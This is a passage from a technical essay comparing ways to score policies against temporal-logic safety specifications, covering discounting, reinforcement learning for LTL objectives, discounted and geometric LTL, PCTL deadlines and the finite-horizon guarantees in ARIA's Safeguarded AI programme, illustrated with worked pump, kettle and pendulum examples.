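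The overtaking criterion, which economists developed in the 1960s to compare growth plans without discounting, does not use λ. It compares the expected number of good years up to year T and ranks one policy above another if it is ahead at every T from some point on, so C overtakes D. If the lead stays above some fixed amount, the discounted comparison gives the same ranking for λ near 1. The discounted comparison can also rank two policies when the lead keeps alternating between them. Suppose p holds in years 1, 4, 5, 8, 9 and so on under one policy, and in years 2, 3, 6, 7, 10 and so on under another. Both satisfy GF p. The difference between their running totals cycles through 1, 0, −1, 0, so neither overtakes the other. The discounted total is higher for the first policy at every λ below 1, by a margin that shrinks to zero as λ approaches 1.

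Ties in the probability of success also matter in practice. *Bi-Objective Lexicographic Optimization in Markov Decision Processes with Related Objectives* (Busatto-Gaston, Chakraborty and colleagues, 2023) considers a robot that crosses a slippery grid with holes in it to reach a target. The model checker Storm returned a policy with the highest probability of success that took 345 steps on average, while another policy with the same probability took 34. The paper's method removes every action that would lower the probability of success, then minimises the expected number of steps, given success, using the remaining actions.

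A tie-break affects the ranking only when policies tie. Policy A, with a 0.10 chance of a violation in year 1, still ranks above policy B, with a 0.11 chance of one in year 100. Their discounted scores are 1 − 0.10λ and 1 − 0.11λ¹⁰⁰, and A's is higher only when λ exceeds about 0.99904. Neither the plain score nor the refined ranking allows a longer delay to offset a higher probability of violation.

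The refined ranking also gives up two properties of the plain score. It no longer has a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility, because it breaks the continuity axiom. A certain violation in year 1,000 ranks between a certain violation in year 20 and no violation, so continuity requires some mixture of the last two to be exactly as good as the first. But any mixture with a chance of no violation has a positive satisfaction probability and ranks above the violation in year 1,000, while a certain violation in year 20 ranks below it. The refined ranking also loses invariance under repeated steps. It measures the expected time to violation in steps, so a policy can win a tie merely because the modeller described its behaviour in finer detail.

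### Learning to maximise the probability

No reinforcement learning algorithm can guarantee a near-optimal policy for every LTL formula within a number of samples fixed in advance, so researchers look for methods that reach the best policy in the limit.

Standard algorithms maximise discounted rewards, so an obvious way to use them is to give the agent a reward of 1 each time it visits an accepting state, which the automaton must do infinitely often for the trace to satisfy the formula. *Eventual Discounting Temporal Logic Counterfactual Experience Replay* (Voloshin, Verma and Yue, 2023) shows how this can go wrong. In its example, a sure action leads to an accepting state that the agent revisits every second step. A gamble leads, with probability 0.6 say, to an accepting state that the agent revisits at every step, and otherwise to a dead end. With λ = 0.99, the expected discounted reward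 is 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, for the sure action and 0.6/(1 − 0.99) = 60 for the gamble. The agent therefore gambles, which lowers its satisfaction probability from 1 to 0.6. Raising λ towards 1 does not help, because the gamble also yields more visits per step on average (0.6 against 0.5). This is why, outside safety properties, the tie-breaking rule has to compare satisfaction probabilities before it uses the limit of a discounted sum.

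Voloshin and colleagues propose eventual discounting, which applies the discount only at visits to accepting states, so the k-th visit is worth λᵏ⁻¹ however long it takes. A run that satisfies the formula has infinitely many visits and earns 1/(1 − λ). A run with only k visits earns (1 − λᵏ)/(1 − λ). The expected reward multiplied by 1 − λ therefore equals the satisfaction probability plus an error from visits during failed runs. They prove that the satisfaction probability of the policy with the highest expected reward is within 2 log(1/λ) × K of the best possible, where K is the largest expected number of visits in a failed run under any policy. If K is 5, the shortfall is at most about 0.10 for λ = 0.99 and 0.01 for λ = 0.999.

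For G p, however, eventual discounting is the same as ordinary discounting. The automaton is in an accepting state at every step until the violation, so every step incurs the discount and the score is again 1 − λᴺ. With λ = 0.99, Policy C would score 0.91, although its satisfaction probability is 0. Policy C visits accepting states 1,000 times on average before it fails, and for a K that large the bound is above 1 and therefore uninformative.

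*Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* makes the more general criticism that such translations preserve the best policy only for a suitable λ, which depends on probabilities the agent doesn't know. Jackermeier and Abate (2024), in *DEEPLTL*, object that eventual discounting ignores speed. For F p, it gives the same return whether p first holds after ten steps or ten thousand. They discount every step instead, and accept that the resulting policy may not have the highest satisfaction probability.

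The algorithm in *Reinforcement Learning with LTL and ω-Regular Objectives* handles the unknown λ by solving a series of discounted problems with λ = 1 − 1/k for k = 1, 2, 3 and so on, each more accurately than the last. The paper gave the first proof that an agent can learn optimal policies in the limit for every LTL formula.

Several more recent methods drop the discount factor. Kazemi, Perez and colleagues (2025) argue in *Average Reward Reinforcement Learning for Omega-Regular and Mean-Payoff Objectives* that a λ close enough to 1 for long-run goals makes learning slow and unstable. Their agent maximises a long-run average reward over one unbroken run, and can then maximise a second average reward among the policies with the highest satisfaction probability. The method covers formulas such as F p and GF p, which stay true when any finite prefix is added to the trace, but not G p.

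Palasamudram and colleagues optimize the probability of reaching a target directly. Their algorithm could calculate how many samples it needs from the smallest transition probability in the MDP, but that probability is unknown. At stage k the algorithm therefore assumes a value of 1/2ᵏ, builds a model from simulated runs and computes the best policy for that model. The assumed value is eventually low enough, and with probability 1 the algorithm produces only optimal policies from some finite stage on, though it cannot detect when it has reached that stage. On nine standard benchmarks, the policies settled at stage 2 in the median case, but in one benchmark plotted in the paper, the upper and lower bounds on the probability began to converge only around stage 16.

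Chang and Bansal (2026), in *Q-Learning for Reachability in MEC-Free MDPs*, use a method that needs no model of the environment. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and corrects its estimates after every step. With discounting, the estimates converge because each round of exact corrections multiplies the largest error by at most λ. Without discounting, that guarantee disappears. Chang and Bansal recover it by measuring each error relative to the expected time until the run ends. If that time is never more than M steps, from any state and under any policy, each round multiplies the largest relative error by at most 1 − 1/M, so M = 1,000 gives the same bound as λ = 0.999. The algorithm does not need M as an input. In tests on standard benchmarks, it needed orders of magnitude fewer samples than the best earlier method, which builds a model.

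Some researchers discount during training but judge the learned policy by its undiscounted satisfaction probability. For example, the thesis *Learning Optimal and Sample-Efficient Decision Policies with Guarantees* (2026) uses the model checker PRISM to compute this probability exactly for each learned policy.

Chang and Bansal's proof requires that the agent cannot stay forever in any region except a final state. One can turn any MDP into this form by merging each such region into a single state, but the learner first has to find the regions. *Near-Optimal Reinforcement Learning for Constrained Recurrence Objectives* (2025), which bounds the number of samples needed for goals like GF p, identifies finding them as a fundamental difficulty. The same difficulty applies to safety properties, since their score depends on the absorbing sets described earlier.

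## The case for discounting the logic

De Alfaro, Henzinger and Majumdar (2003) argue in *Discounting the future in systems theory* that, for software that never stops running, a possible bug in the distant future is less troubling than one today. They apply the economists' discount weight λⁿ to the properties that engineers verify.

An engineer can agree that a later bug matters less without having any pure time preference. If the bug comes later, the system gives more years of good service first, there is more time to find and repair the bug, and the owner may have replaced the system by then. If the owner scraps the system each year with probability 1 − λ, it is still running after n years with probability λⁿ, which is the same formula as discounting by a factor of λ per year. The other two reasons don't imply any particular λ.

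### Grading and robustness

Computation tree logic (CTL) is a relative of LTL whose formulas also specify whether a property must hold in every possible future or only in some. De Alfaro and colleagues designed a discounted version in which a formula has a value between 0 and 1 instead of being true or false. They wanted discounting to serve two purposes.

One purpose of discounting the logic is to grade how well a system meets its specification, even if the system is certain to violate it eventually. Discounting therefore separates policies C and D, which both have a satisfaction probability of 0.

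The other purpose of discounting is to make the score robust to small errors in the model. Suppose engineers model a power plant as having no hazard, but the real plant has a hazard of one in a billion a year. The satisfaction probability of G p is 1 in the model and 0 in reality. With λ = 0.99, the discounted score is 1 in the model and about 0.9999999 in reality. For a small hazard h, the score (1 − λ)/(1 − λ + λh) is close to 1 − hλ/(1 − λ), so the error in the score is about 99 times the error in the hazard. With λ = 0.9999, the error in the score is about 9,999 times the error in the hazard, so the score is less robust for a more patient evaluator.

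De Alfaro and colleagues prove more generally that, for any tolerance, a formula's values in two models with the same states differ by no more than that tolerance if the transition probabilities are similar enough. If the values are averages over whole traces, the required similarity depends on how deeply the formula nests its operators.

They also found that "eventually" becomes ambiguous when a fact can be partly true. For example, a quantity q might be 0.2 in the current state and either 1 or 0, with equal probability, in the next. If the discount factor λ is 0.8, an observer who records the highest discounted value of q on each run gets 0.8 or 0.2, which is 0.5 on average. Someone who must either take the 0.2 now or give it up and move on does best by moving on, which yields 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4 on average. De Alfaro and colleagues compare the observer's value to the highest water level in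 a vessel, and the chooser's to a bonus paid on retirement. They recommend the observer's value for specifications, and discounted LTL uses it too. The two values agree for simple formulas about facts that are either true or false.

### From a formula to a number

Defenders of the plain probability advise designers to write any deadline into the formula. Almagor, Boker and Kupferman (2014), in *Discounting in LTL*, reply that deadlines cut the future into finitely many zones, whereas the difference between near and far is gradual. Their logic keeps all of LTL's operators and adds discounted ones. It gives each formula a value on a trace by the following rules:

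- A plain fact has the value 1 if it is true at the first position of the trace, and 0 otherwise.
- ¬φ has the value 1 minus the value of φ.
- "φ or ψ" has the larger of the two values, and "φ and ψ" the smaller.
- X φ has the value of φ on the trace that starts one step later.
- For the discounted "φ until ψ", consider each position i in turn. Multiply the value of ψ at i by λⁱ, multiply the value of φ at each earlier position j by λʲ, and keep the smallest of these products. The value of the formula is the supremum of the results over all i, meaning the least number that none of them exceeds.

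Without the powers of λ, the last rule gives the ordinary "until".

The kettle formula, on U boiled, shows how the rule works. Suppose the kettle stays on and the water first boils at step n. For i = n, the products are 1, λ, λ², …, λⁿ, and the smallest is λⁿ. Any earlier i gives 0, because the water has not boiled yet, and no later i gives more than λⁿ. The value is therefore λⁿ. If the kettle turns off before the water boils, the value is 0.

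F p means "true until p", so its value is λⁿ if p first holds at step n. G p means ¬F ¬p, so its value is 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n. With yearly steps and λ = 0.97, the value is 0.74 for first reaching a goal in year 10 and 0.26 for a first failure in year 10.

Almagor and colleagues allow the weight to be any function of the delay that strictly decreases towards 0, such as 1/(n + 1). Alur and colleagues allow only powers of λ and require every temporal operator, including X, to discount. They call the logic uniformly discounted if all the operators share one λ.

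These rules take maxima and minima, not sums, so discounted G p still ignores everything after the first failure. A system that fails in year 10 and works again from year 11 onwards scores 0.26, the same as one that fails in year 10 for good. A designer who wants to reward repairs therefore needs discounted CTL's third operator, which averages p over the whole trace by adding up its discounted values and multiplying the total by 1 − λ. This operator gives the system with the one-year outage 1 − 0.03 × 0.97¹⁰, or about 0.98, and the system that never recovers 0.26.

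### Two discount factors

The formulas FG p and GF p each contain two operators, which can have different discount factors, λ₁ for the outer operator and λ₂ for the inner one.

For FG p, Alur and colleagues look at each unbroken block of steps in which p holds. A block that starts at step n and lasts m steps is worth λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ), and the formula takes the value of the best block. A lower λ₁ makes an early start matter more, and a higher λ₂ makes length matter more because short blocks are then worth less.

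GF p is equivalent to ¬FG ¬p, so its value is 1 minus the largest penalty for any gap, where a gap is a block of steps in which p fails. A gap that starts at step n and lasts m steps has a penalty of λ₁ⁿ(1 − λ₂ᵐ). A lower λ₂ makes the penalty large even for short gaps, while λ₁ sets how far ahead a gap still matters. Alur and colleagues describe λ₁ as a preference for more occurrences of p, which is less exact because only the gap with the largest penalty affects the value.

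The next table uses λ₁ = 0.99 and λ₂ = 0.95.

| Formula | When p holds | Plain LTL | Discounted value |
|---|---|---|---|
| FG p | never for 100 years, then always | true | 0.37 |
| FG p | always for a million years, then never | false | just under 1 |
| FG p | always, except in year 50 | true | 0.92 |
| GF p | every second year | true | 0.95 |
| GF p | in years 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on | true | 0.43 |
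| GF p | once a century | true | 0.02 |
| GF p | every second year for 1,000 years, then never | false | 0.95 |

The first two rows show the pendulums from earlier, and discounting reverses their order. In the row with the doubling years, the gap from year 33 to year 63 carries the largest penalty. Later gaps are longer, but they start so late that they carry smaller penalties.

Discounted values don't depend on the infinite future the way tail properties do. This suits anyone who thinks a million good years should count for something, but not a designer who needs a system to run forever, because a system that stops for good after 1,000 years gets almost the same score as one that never stops.

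### Operators that expire at random

Littman, Topcu and colleagues (2017) introduce time preference differently in *Environment-Independent Task Specifications via GLTL*, starting from a difficulty with ordinary rewards. In their example, an agent should reach a goal without entering a bad state, and it has two actions. The rough action always spends one step in a bad state and then reaches the goal. The risky action reaches the goal cleanly with probability 1 − p, but otherwise leaves the agent stuck in a bad state forever. Only the risky action can succeed, so it is the right choice whenever p is below 1.

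Suppose the designer gives a reward of 1 for the goal and a penalty of r for each step in a bad state, with λ = 0.8. Being stuck forever costs r(1 + 0.8 + 0.8² + …) = 5r. The rough action is worth 0.8 − r, and the risky one is worth 0.8(1 − p) − 5pr. The agent therefore prefers the risky action only if

r(1 − 5p) > 0.8p.

If p is 0.1, any penalty above 0.16 works. If p is 0.3, the left side is negative for every positive r, so no penalty works. The designer would have to know p before choosing a reward, and for some values of p no reward would work.

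In Littman and colleagues' geometric LTL, a formula is still either true or false, but each temporal operator expires with a fixed probability at every step. F q is true if q happens before the operator expires, and G q is true if q does not fail before then. If the operator survives each step with probability λ, it survives n steps with probability λⁿ, so a single F or G has the same expected value as in discounted LTL. The formula for the task is ¬bad U goal. The rough action always makes it false, while the risky action may make it true, so the agent prefers the risky action for every p below 1.

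Discounted LTL and geometric LTL differ when a formula has several operators. Take "G p and F ¬p", and suppose p first fails in year 23, with λ = 0.97. Each part has a value of about 0.50, and discounted LTL takes the smaller value, also about 0.50. In geometric LTL the two operators expire independently, so the probability that both parts are true is 0.50 × 0.50 = 0.25. Alur and colleagues also object that the meaning of nested operators in geometric LTL is unclear. When operators are nested, Littman and colleagues' construction runs only one test of the inner formula at a time. It restarts the test after a failure inside "eventually" and after a success inside "always". LTL instead evaluates the inner formula from every position.

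Standard methods can solve problems specified in geometric LTL. Littman and colleagues turn each formula into a small MDP and combine it with the MDP of the environment. In one of their tests, an agent on a 25-cell grid has to reach a red cell without touching a blue one, and then reach a green cell. The combined model has 98 states. The agent walks around a wall of blue cells to get to red, then goes straight through the wall to green, because the ban on blue ends once it reaches red.

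### Checking a system

Almagor and colleagues study systems that have choices but no probabilities, and they define a system's value as the value of its worst trace. They show how to decide whether that value reaches a given threshold.

Although a discounted formula can have infinitely many values, checking whether its value meets a threshold requires examining only a finite stretch of time. Suppose an engineer wants to know whether G p has a value of at least 0.9, with λ = 0.97. A first failure in year 75 gives a value just under 0.9, and one in year 76 gives a value just over it. Failures after year 75 therefore cannot change the answer. Nakagawa and Hasuo (2014), in *Near-Optimal Scheduling for LTL with Future Discounting*, call this cut-off the event horizon.

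Almagor and colleagues use it to build a finite automaton whose states record claims such as "the value of F ¬p from here is above 0.1". Each step without a failure of p raises the threshold that a later failure must exceed, and the automaton rejects the claim once the threshold passes 1. With powers of λ as weights, the problem is in PSPACE, the class of problems solvable with memory polynomial in the size of the input. Checking ordinary LTL is in the same class, so grading by date adds little computational difficulty here.

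Almagor and colleagues prove that no algorithm can decide the threshold question if the logic also lets designers take the midpoint of two values, as they might to balance speed against safety. With midpoints, a formula can test whether two delays are equal. If the delays have weights x and y, the formula takes the smaller of (x + 1 − y)/2 and (1 − x + y)/2. The result is 1/2 − |x − y|/2, which equals 1/2 only when the delays are the same. By comparing delays, formulas can check the steps of a computer program that stores numbers as delays. An algorithm for the threshold question could therefore decide whether any such program halts, which no algorithm can do.

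Nakagawa and Hasuo show that designers can still use the midpoint if they accept an approximate answer. Their algorithm finds a trace whose value is within any chosen margin of the best possible. The margin is sometimes necessary because there may be no best trace. For example, suppose a formula combines a discounted G p with an undiscounted F ¬p, and the agent decides when p fails. If p fails in year n, the formula has the value 1 − λⁿ, so waiting another year always increases the value. If p never fails, the value is 0. The agent has the same incentive to keep postponing as the controller that never swings up its pendulum.

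### Finding the best policy

In an MDP, the score of a policy is the expected value of the formula. For uniformly discounted LTL, Alur and colleagues compute the best policy by translating the formula into a reward machine, which is a finite automaton that pays a reward at each step. The sum of the rewards, weighted by λⁿ, equals the value of the formula:

- For G p, the machine pays 1 − λ at every step until p fails, and nothing from then on. The weighted sum is 1 − λⁿ if p first fails at step n.
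- For ¬φ, the machine replaces each reward c that it would pay for φ with (1 − λ) − c.
- For "φ or ψ", the machine keeps track of the difference between the two weighted sums so far. From step n onwards neither sum can grow by more than λⁿ. When the difference reaches λⁿ, the smaller sum can no longer overtake the larger, and the machine drops it.

The machine only has to track finitely many differences, so it has finitely many states. An agent that uses these states as its memory can treat the task as an ordinary discounted-reward problem.

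How much memory the agent needs depends on λ. If both operators in the earlier example, "G p and F ¬p", are discounted and the agent ends p in year n, the formula's value is 1 − λⁿ or λⁿ, whichever is smaller. This value is largest when both are close to 1/2. An agent that can end p whenever it likes should wait 23 years if λ is 0.97, 69 years if it is 0.99 and 693 years if it is 0.999, and it needs enough memory to count them. Under plain LTL the formula is a contradiction, so every policy scores 0.

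With two discount factors, the count can grow without limit. Alur and colleagues prove this with the formula "FG p and F q", where the G and the second F have the factor λ₂ and the first F has a smaller factor λ₁. The system spends a random number of years, k, in a starting state. It then moves to a state where p holds, and the agent chooses how many years, m, to stay there before moving on permanently to a state where q holds. The formula has the smaller of the values

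λ₁ᵏ(1 − λ₂ᵐ) and λ₂ᵏ⁺ᵐ.

A longer stay raises the value on the left and lowers the one on the right, so the best m makes them as close as possible. With λ₁ = 0.95 and λ₂ = 0.99, the best m is about 69 years if the system leaves the starting state at once, 92 years if k is 10, 217 years if k is 50 and 412 years if k is 100. The longer the system takes to leave the starting state, the longer the agent should stay, and since k has no upper limit, no finite memory is enough.

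Computing the best policy exactly in this general case was an open problem in 2023, but an algorithm can approximate it, at least in principle. If the largest discount factor is 0.99, nothing that happens after year 459 can change a formula's value by more than 0.01, so the algorithm can look for the best policy over 459 years and ignore later years. But that policy may depend on the full history of the relevant facts, and even a single fact has 2⁴⁵⁹ possible histories over that period.

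*The Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2025) studies a simpler question about discounting, which is whether, for two given rewards, some sequence of them has a discounted sum exactly equal to a target. It is also unresolved, as no one knows whether an algorithm can always answer it. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* (2026) extends the question to systems with chance, and one of its optimisation problems remains open because a solution would also answer the original question. Both papers suggest that exact answers about discounted sums are hard to get even in very simple settings, though neither is about discounted LTL.

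### One number for likelihood and date

Policies with very different risks can have the same discounted score. The policies below all score 0.90 for G p, to two decimal places, when λ is 0.97.

| Risk of a first violation | Satisfaction probability | Discounted score |
|---|---|---|
| Certain in year 76 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 50% in year 53, otherwise none | 0.50 | 0.90 |
| 20% in year 23, otherwise none | 0.80 | 0.90 |
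| 10% at once, otherwise none | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 0.34% in every year not yet violated | 0 | 0.90 |

A regulator who sees only the score cannot tell a system that will probably never fail from one that will certainly fail within a lifetime. This is a serious defect in a safety report, because some readers may need to act on the likelihood of failure and others on its date. An insurer has to know how likely a claim is this year, and an engineer planning a replacement has to know when the system will wear out.

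The score still limits the probability of an early violation. A violation in year n lowers the score by λⁿ, so if the probability of a violation by year T is P, the score is at most 1 − P × λᵀ. A score of 0.90 limits the probability of a violation to 14% by year 10 and 25% by year 30. From year 76 onwards it sets no limit. The satisfaction probability is at most the discounted score of G p, but it can be as low as 0.

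The mixture is less of a problem for someone who uses the score only to choose between policies, since every von Neumann–Morgenstern utility combines how likely an outcome is with how good it is. If 1 − λⁿ measures how good it is to have the first violation in year n, the evaluator should be indifferent among the five policies. She can test this by asking which certain violation date she would find as good as a coin toss between a violation now and no violation ever. If her answer is year 23, her λ is about 0.97, and if it is year 100, about 0.993. If her answers to other gambles don't fit the same λ, no discount factor represents her preferences.

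An analyst can also report the satisfaction probability next to the discounted score. Together they separate likelihood from date, because

1 − discounted score = (probability of a violation) × (average of λⁿ over the violations).

The two factors are 1 and 0.10 for the policy with a certain violation in year 76, and 0.10 and 1 for the policy with an immediate 10% risk. These factors don't fully describe the timing of the risk. A constant hazard of 0.34% a year also gives 1 and 0.10, but it carries a risk of about 3% in the first decade, when the policy with the year-76 violation carries none.

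Another solution is Almagor and colleagues' logic, which lets designers discount some operators and not others. In "every request eventually gets a response", a designer can discount "eventually" but not "every". The value then depends on the longest wait for a response, and a slow response in year one million lowers it as much as a slow response in year one. Their example is a disk whose bits flip at random. A repair procedure at first adds errors and then removes more and more of them. An undiscounted "always" around discounted operators gives a higher value to a disk that starts the procedure often and lets it run for a long time, and a single short run permanently lowers the value.

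Such formulas favor prompt answers and treat early and late requests equally, which is probably what many designers want. But they work poorly in systems with persistent risk. Suppose a request arrives every year, and each year the server answers all outstanding requests with probability 0.9, independently of other years. Over an infinite run, waits of every length occur with probability 1, so the longest wait has no limit and the value is 0. The value is also 0 if the server answers with probability 0.01, so the undiscounted "always" brings back the tie between policies C and D.

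Almagor and colleagues also let a value tend to a number z other than 0 as the delay grows. They suggest z = 1/2 for a designer who is ambivalent about the future. In their example, a scheduler has the option of running a tool that tidies the disk. The formula's value is 1/2 if the tool never runs and higher if it does.

This changes how to interpret the number but does little to separate likelihood from date. If p first holds at step n, F p now has the value λⁿ + (1 − λⁿ)z, which equals z + (1 − z)λⁿ. This is the old value scaled by 1 − z and shifted by z, so the ranking of policies stays the same. The same is true of G p. Changing z can alter a ranking only for a compound formula, where "and" and "or" compare the values of the parts.

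The mixture comes from averaging over chance. In a system without probabilities, with λ = 0.97, a value of at least 0.90 for G p means that no trace violates p before year 76. A random system can keep this clear meaning if we compute the probability that the value reaches 0.90 instead of the average value. *The Stochastic Target Discounted-Sum Problem* shows how to approximate such probabilities to any precision for discounted rewards in Markov chains. For G p the problem is much simpler, because the probability of reaching 0.90 is just the probability of no violation in the first 75 years.

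## The case for a fixed horizon

An evaluator who wants to know the probability of no violation in the first 75 years can use it as the score directly, without a discount factor. She picks a horizon T and scores a policy by Pr(N > T), where N is again the year of the first violation. This is an expected utility too. The utility of a first violation in year n is

u(n) = 0 if n ≤ T, and u(n) = 1 if n > T.

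All of the time preference falls between years T and T + 1.

### Deadlines in PCTL

The standard language for such requirements is probabilistic computation tree logic (PCTL), which Hans Hansson and Bengt Jonsson published in 1994. It adds deadlines and probabilities to CTL. Its main operator is a time-bounded "until". The formula

P≥r [p U≤T q]

is true in a state if, starting from that state, there is a probability of at least r that q becomes true within T steps and p is true at every step before. Two more operators follow from this one:

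- **F≤T q** ("q within T steps") is the special case in which p is a statement that is always true.
- **G≤T p** ("p now and for the next T steps") holds exactly when F≤T ¬p does not. Its probability is 1 minus the probability of F≤T ¬p.

In Hansson and Jonsson's example, a system must carry out each requested service within 2 seconds with at least 98% probability. This deadline is soft because the system may miss it in up to 2% of cases, which is acceptable for services where a delay is not disastrous. A reactor needs a much higher threshold, though no system with a persistent hazard can reach 100%.

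A PCTL formula is either true or false. If the probability threshold r is 0.99, policies with probabilities of 0.991 and 0.9999 both pass, while policies with 0.989 and 0.2 both fail. Ranking policies therefore requires using the probability inside the formula.

A simple recurrence computes that probability by working backwards from the deadline. Let V(k, s) be the probability of p U≤k q when the system starts in state s:

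- If q is true in s, V(k, s) = 1.
- If q is false in s, and either p is false too or k = 0, V(k, s) = 0.
- Otherwise, V(k, s) is the average of V(k − 1, s′) over the possible next states s′, weighted by their probabilities.

For example, a pump can be sound, worn or broken. Each year, a sound pump stays sound with probability 0.9 and becomes worn with probability 0.1. The operator overhauls a worn pump, which makes it sound again with probability 0.9 and breaks it with probability 0.1. A broken pump stays broken. The table gives the probability of F≤k broken.

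| Years left (k) | Sound | Worn | Broken |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0.019 | 0.109 | 1 |

Each row depends only on the row above it. For a sound pump with three years left, the probability of breaking is 0.9 × 0.01 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.019. So a sound pump survives three years with probability 0.981, and a worn one with probability 0.891. The formula P≥0.98 [G≤3 ¬broken] is therefore true only of the sound pump.

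The amount of computation grows in proportion to T and to the number of possible transitions. A safety property like this one doesn't require the search for absorbing sets that made the infinite run difficult. If the operator has a choice of actions, the recurrence uses the best action in each state at each step. The best action can then depend on how many steps are left, so the policy has to keep track of them.

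### Reasons to stop at year T

When a fixed period ends, everyone can tell whether the system met its specification. A 100-year record is enough to tell whether G≤100 p held, whereas no finite record can confirm G p. Testing whether the probability really was 0.99 takes records from many similar systems.

The score can also still be read as an ordinary probability. If G≤100 p has a probability of 0.99, about one such system in a hundred will violate p within the century. A discounted score combines how likely a violation is with when it happens.

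The argument that seems strongest to me concerns the model. Any forecast of a system's behaviour relies on a description of its surroundings, and few descriptions stay accurate for long. Dalrymple and colleagues give a simple calculation for this. Suppose a proof shows that a policy meets a specification for n steps in the model, and the model is wrong with probability at most ε per step. The policy then meets the specification in the real world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. With ε = 0.001, this is 0.99 for 10 steps, 0.90 for 100 and 0.37 for 1,000. Over an infinite run it is 0, so even a perfect proof about the model would guarantee nothing. (The true probability may be higher, since not every error in the model leads to a violation.)

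Small errors in the hazard also have a limited effect on the T-year score. If engineers believe a plant is perfectly safe but it has a hazard of h per year, their T-year score is too high by at most T × h. For the power plant with an unnoticed hazard of one in a billion per year, the error over a century is at most one in ten million, whereas the undiscounted score falls from 1 to 0 once the hazard is included.

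### Finite horizons in Safeguarded AI

Fixed horizons have had influential support in AI safety. The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a public research funder, runs a programme to develop quantitative guarantees for AI systems, along the lines of the guaranteed-safe AI framework. In the programme's original thesis, *Safeguarded AI*, Dalrymple (2024) asks for training methods that achieve "domain-specific, finite-horizon safety guarantees". A typical proof would show that if condition A is true of the system at time t₀, the probability that condition B is true at time t₁ lies within a stated range. Condition B describes only the state at t₁, so a guarantee that nothing went wrong in between needs a state that includes a record of past violations.

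Dalrymple's earlier plan, from 2022, also used finite periods. *An Open Agency Architecture for Safe Transformative AI*, which he published under his online name, davidad, proposed a "Deontic Sufficiency Hypothesis" about finite trajectories, which are traces that stop after finitely many steps. It holds that people could find a set of understandable features of such trajectories, each with a value of 0 or less, for which values near 0 would make humanity's survival highly probable and could be achieved with existing or foreseeable technology. This is a strong assumption, because the features cover only a finite period while survival has no end date.

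In the same plan, a time limit is itself a safety measure. The coalition in charge might limit the top-level policy to some number of decades. A longer limit leaves more time to solve a more ambitious version of the alignment problem. A shorter one reduces the harm from "lock-in", meaning arrangements that people can't later undo, presumably because an agent that doesn't care what happens after year T has no reason to entrench anything beyond it. Critics of fixed horizons object to this indifference. Whether it is a merit or a defect depends on whether one worries more about an agent neglecting the far future or trying to control it.

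The programme has changed since then. A March 2024 note on the 2022 plan calls it largely outdated and refers readers to the ARIA thesis. ARIA's April 2025 call for proposals, *Safeguarded AI* (2025), repeated the request for finite-horizon guarantees. Later that year, shortly before applications for the main grant closed, ARIA dropped the whole machine-learning area that included this request. In an interview published by ARIA, *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explained that frontier models had improved faster than he expected and that many of the capabilities he had planned to fund would soon arrive anyway.

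The second version of the thesis, Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* (May 2026), describes specifications as "probabilistic temporal-logic claims" and no longer mentions a finite horizon. I don't think this reflects a change of view about time. The wording disappeared along with the part of the programme it belonged to, neither document contains an argument against a finite horizon, and a temporal-logic claim may or may not have a deadline.

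### Tail properties on finite traces

A fixed horizon suits safety properties much better than tail properties. In 2013 Giuseppe De Giacomo and Moshe Vardi defined LTL on finite traces (LTLf), which uses the same formulas as LTL but evaluates them on traces that end. *Symbolic Synthesis for LTLf+ Obligations* (2026) states that in LTLf, "p until q" requires q to become true before the trace ends, and "next p" is false at the last position because no position follows it.

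Under these rules GF p and FG p mean the same thing, namely that p is true at the last position:

- GF p requires p to be true then or later at every position, including the last, where "later" no longer exists. So p must be true at the end. If it is, every earlier position has a later one at which p is true.
- FG p requires some position from which p stays true until the end. So p must again be true at the end. If it is, the last position is itself such a position.

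Over a century, a pendulum that hangs down for 99 years and swings up in year 100 satisfies both formulas, while one that stays up for 99 years and then falls satisfies neither. An agent maximising the probability of either formula therefore needs the pendulum to be up only at the final step.

Lengthening the horizon doesn't help. One example is a system that fails each year with a fixed probability, independently of other years, and that engineers always repair before the next year.

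| Yearly probability of failure | FG p or GF p over T years, for any T | FG p, infinite run | GF p, infinite run |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.999 | 0 | 1 |
| 5% | 0.95 | 0 | 1 |
| 99% | 0.01 | 0 | 1 |

The finite-horizon number is the chance that the system works in one given year. It is useful, and it separates systems with the same infinite-run scores, but it doesn't approximate either score. For G p, by contrast, the T-year probability falls towards the satisfaction probability as T grows.

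A later logic, LTLf+, extends LTLf to infinite traces. Its formulas describe which finite prefixes of a trace satisfy an LTLf formula. GF p then requires p to hold at the end of infinitely many prefixes, and FG p requires it to hold at the end of all but finitely many. *Infinite Trace Objectives with Finite Trace Techniques* (2026) translates LTL formulas into this logic. The translation restores the difference between the two properties but gives up the horizon. A designer who wants to keep the horizon can require p at least once in every ten years until year T. People can check this property at year T, and it doesn't depend on the last step alone.

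### Harm after the last year

Because nothing after year T affects the score, a policy can improve its score by delaying harm past the horizon. Suppose one way of storing toxic waste is certain to leak in year 101, and another has a 1% chance of leaking in year 50 and otherwise never leaks. With a horizon of 100 years, the first scores 1 and the second scores 0.99.

The same thing happens in less contrived cases. Suppose the pump's operator can either overhaul a worn pump or keep running it. Running it has a 0.05 chance of breaking it and otherwise leaves it worn. An overhaul is riskier in the short run because it has a 0.1 chance of breaking the pump, but it usually restores the pump to a sound state. The next table gives the probability that a worn pump survives the remaining years if the operator makes the best choices afterwards.

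| Years left | Run it worn | Overhaul it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.950 | 0.900 |
| 2 | 0.903 | 0.900 |
| 3 | 0.857 | 0.896 |

The best policy is to overhaul a worn pump if three or more years are left and neglect it in the last two. Over a three-year period that begins with a sound pump, neglect raises the probability of success from 0.981 to 0.986, but it also raises the probability that the pump is worn at the end from 9% to 26%. If a second three-year period follows and the operator again plans only for that period, the pump gets through all six years with probability 0.949, compared with 0.959 if the operator plans for six years from the start.

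Moving the horizon forward every year avoids this particular neglect, but it can make the agent reverse its own earlier plans.

### Ending in a safe state

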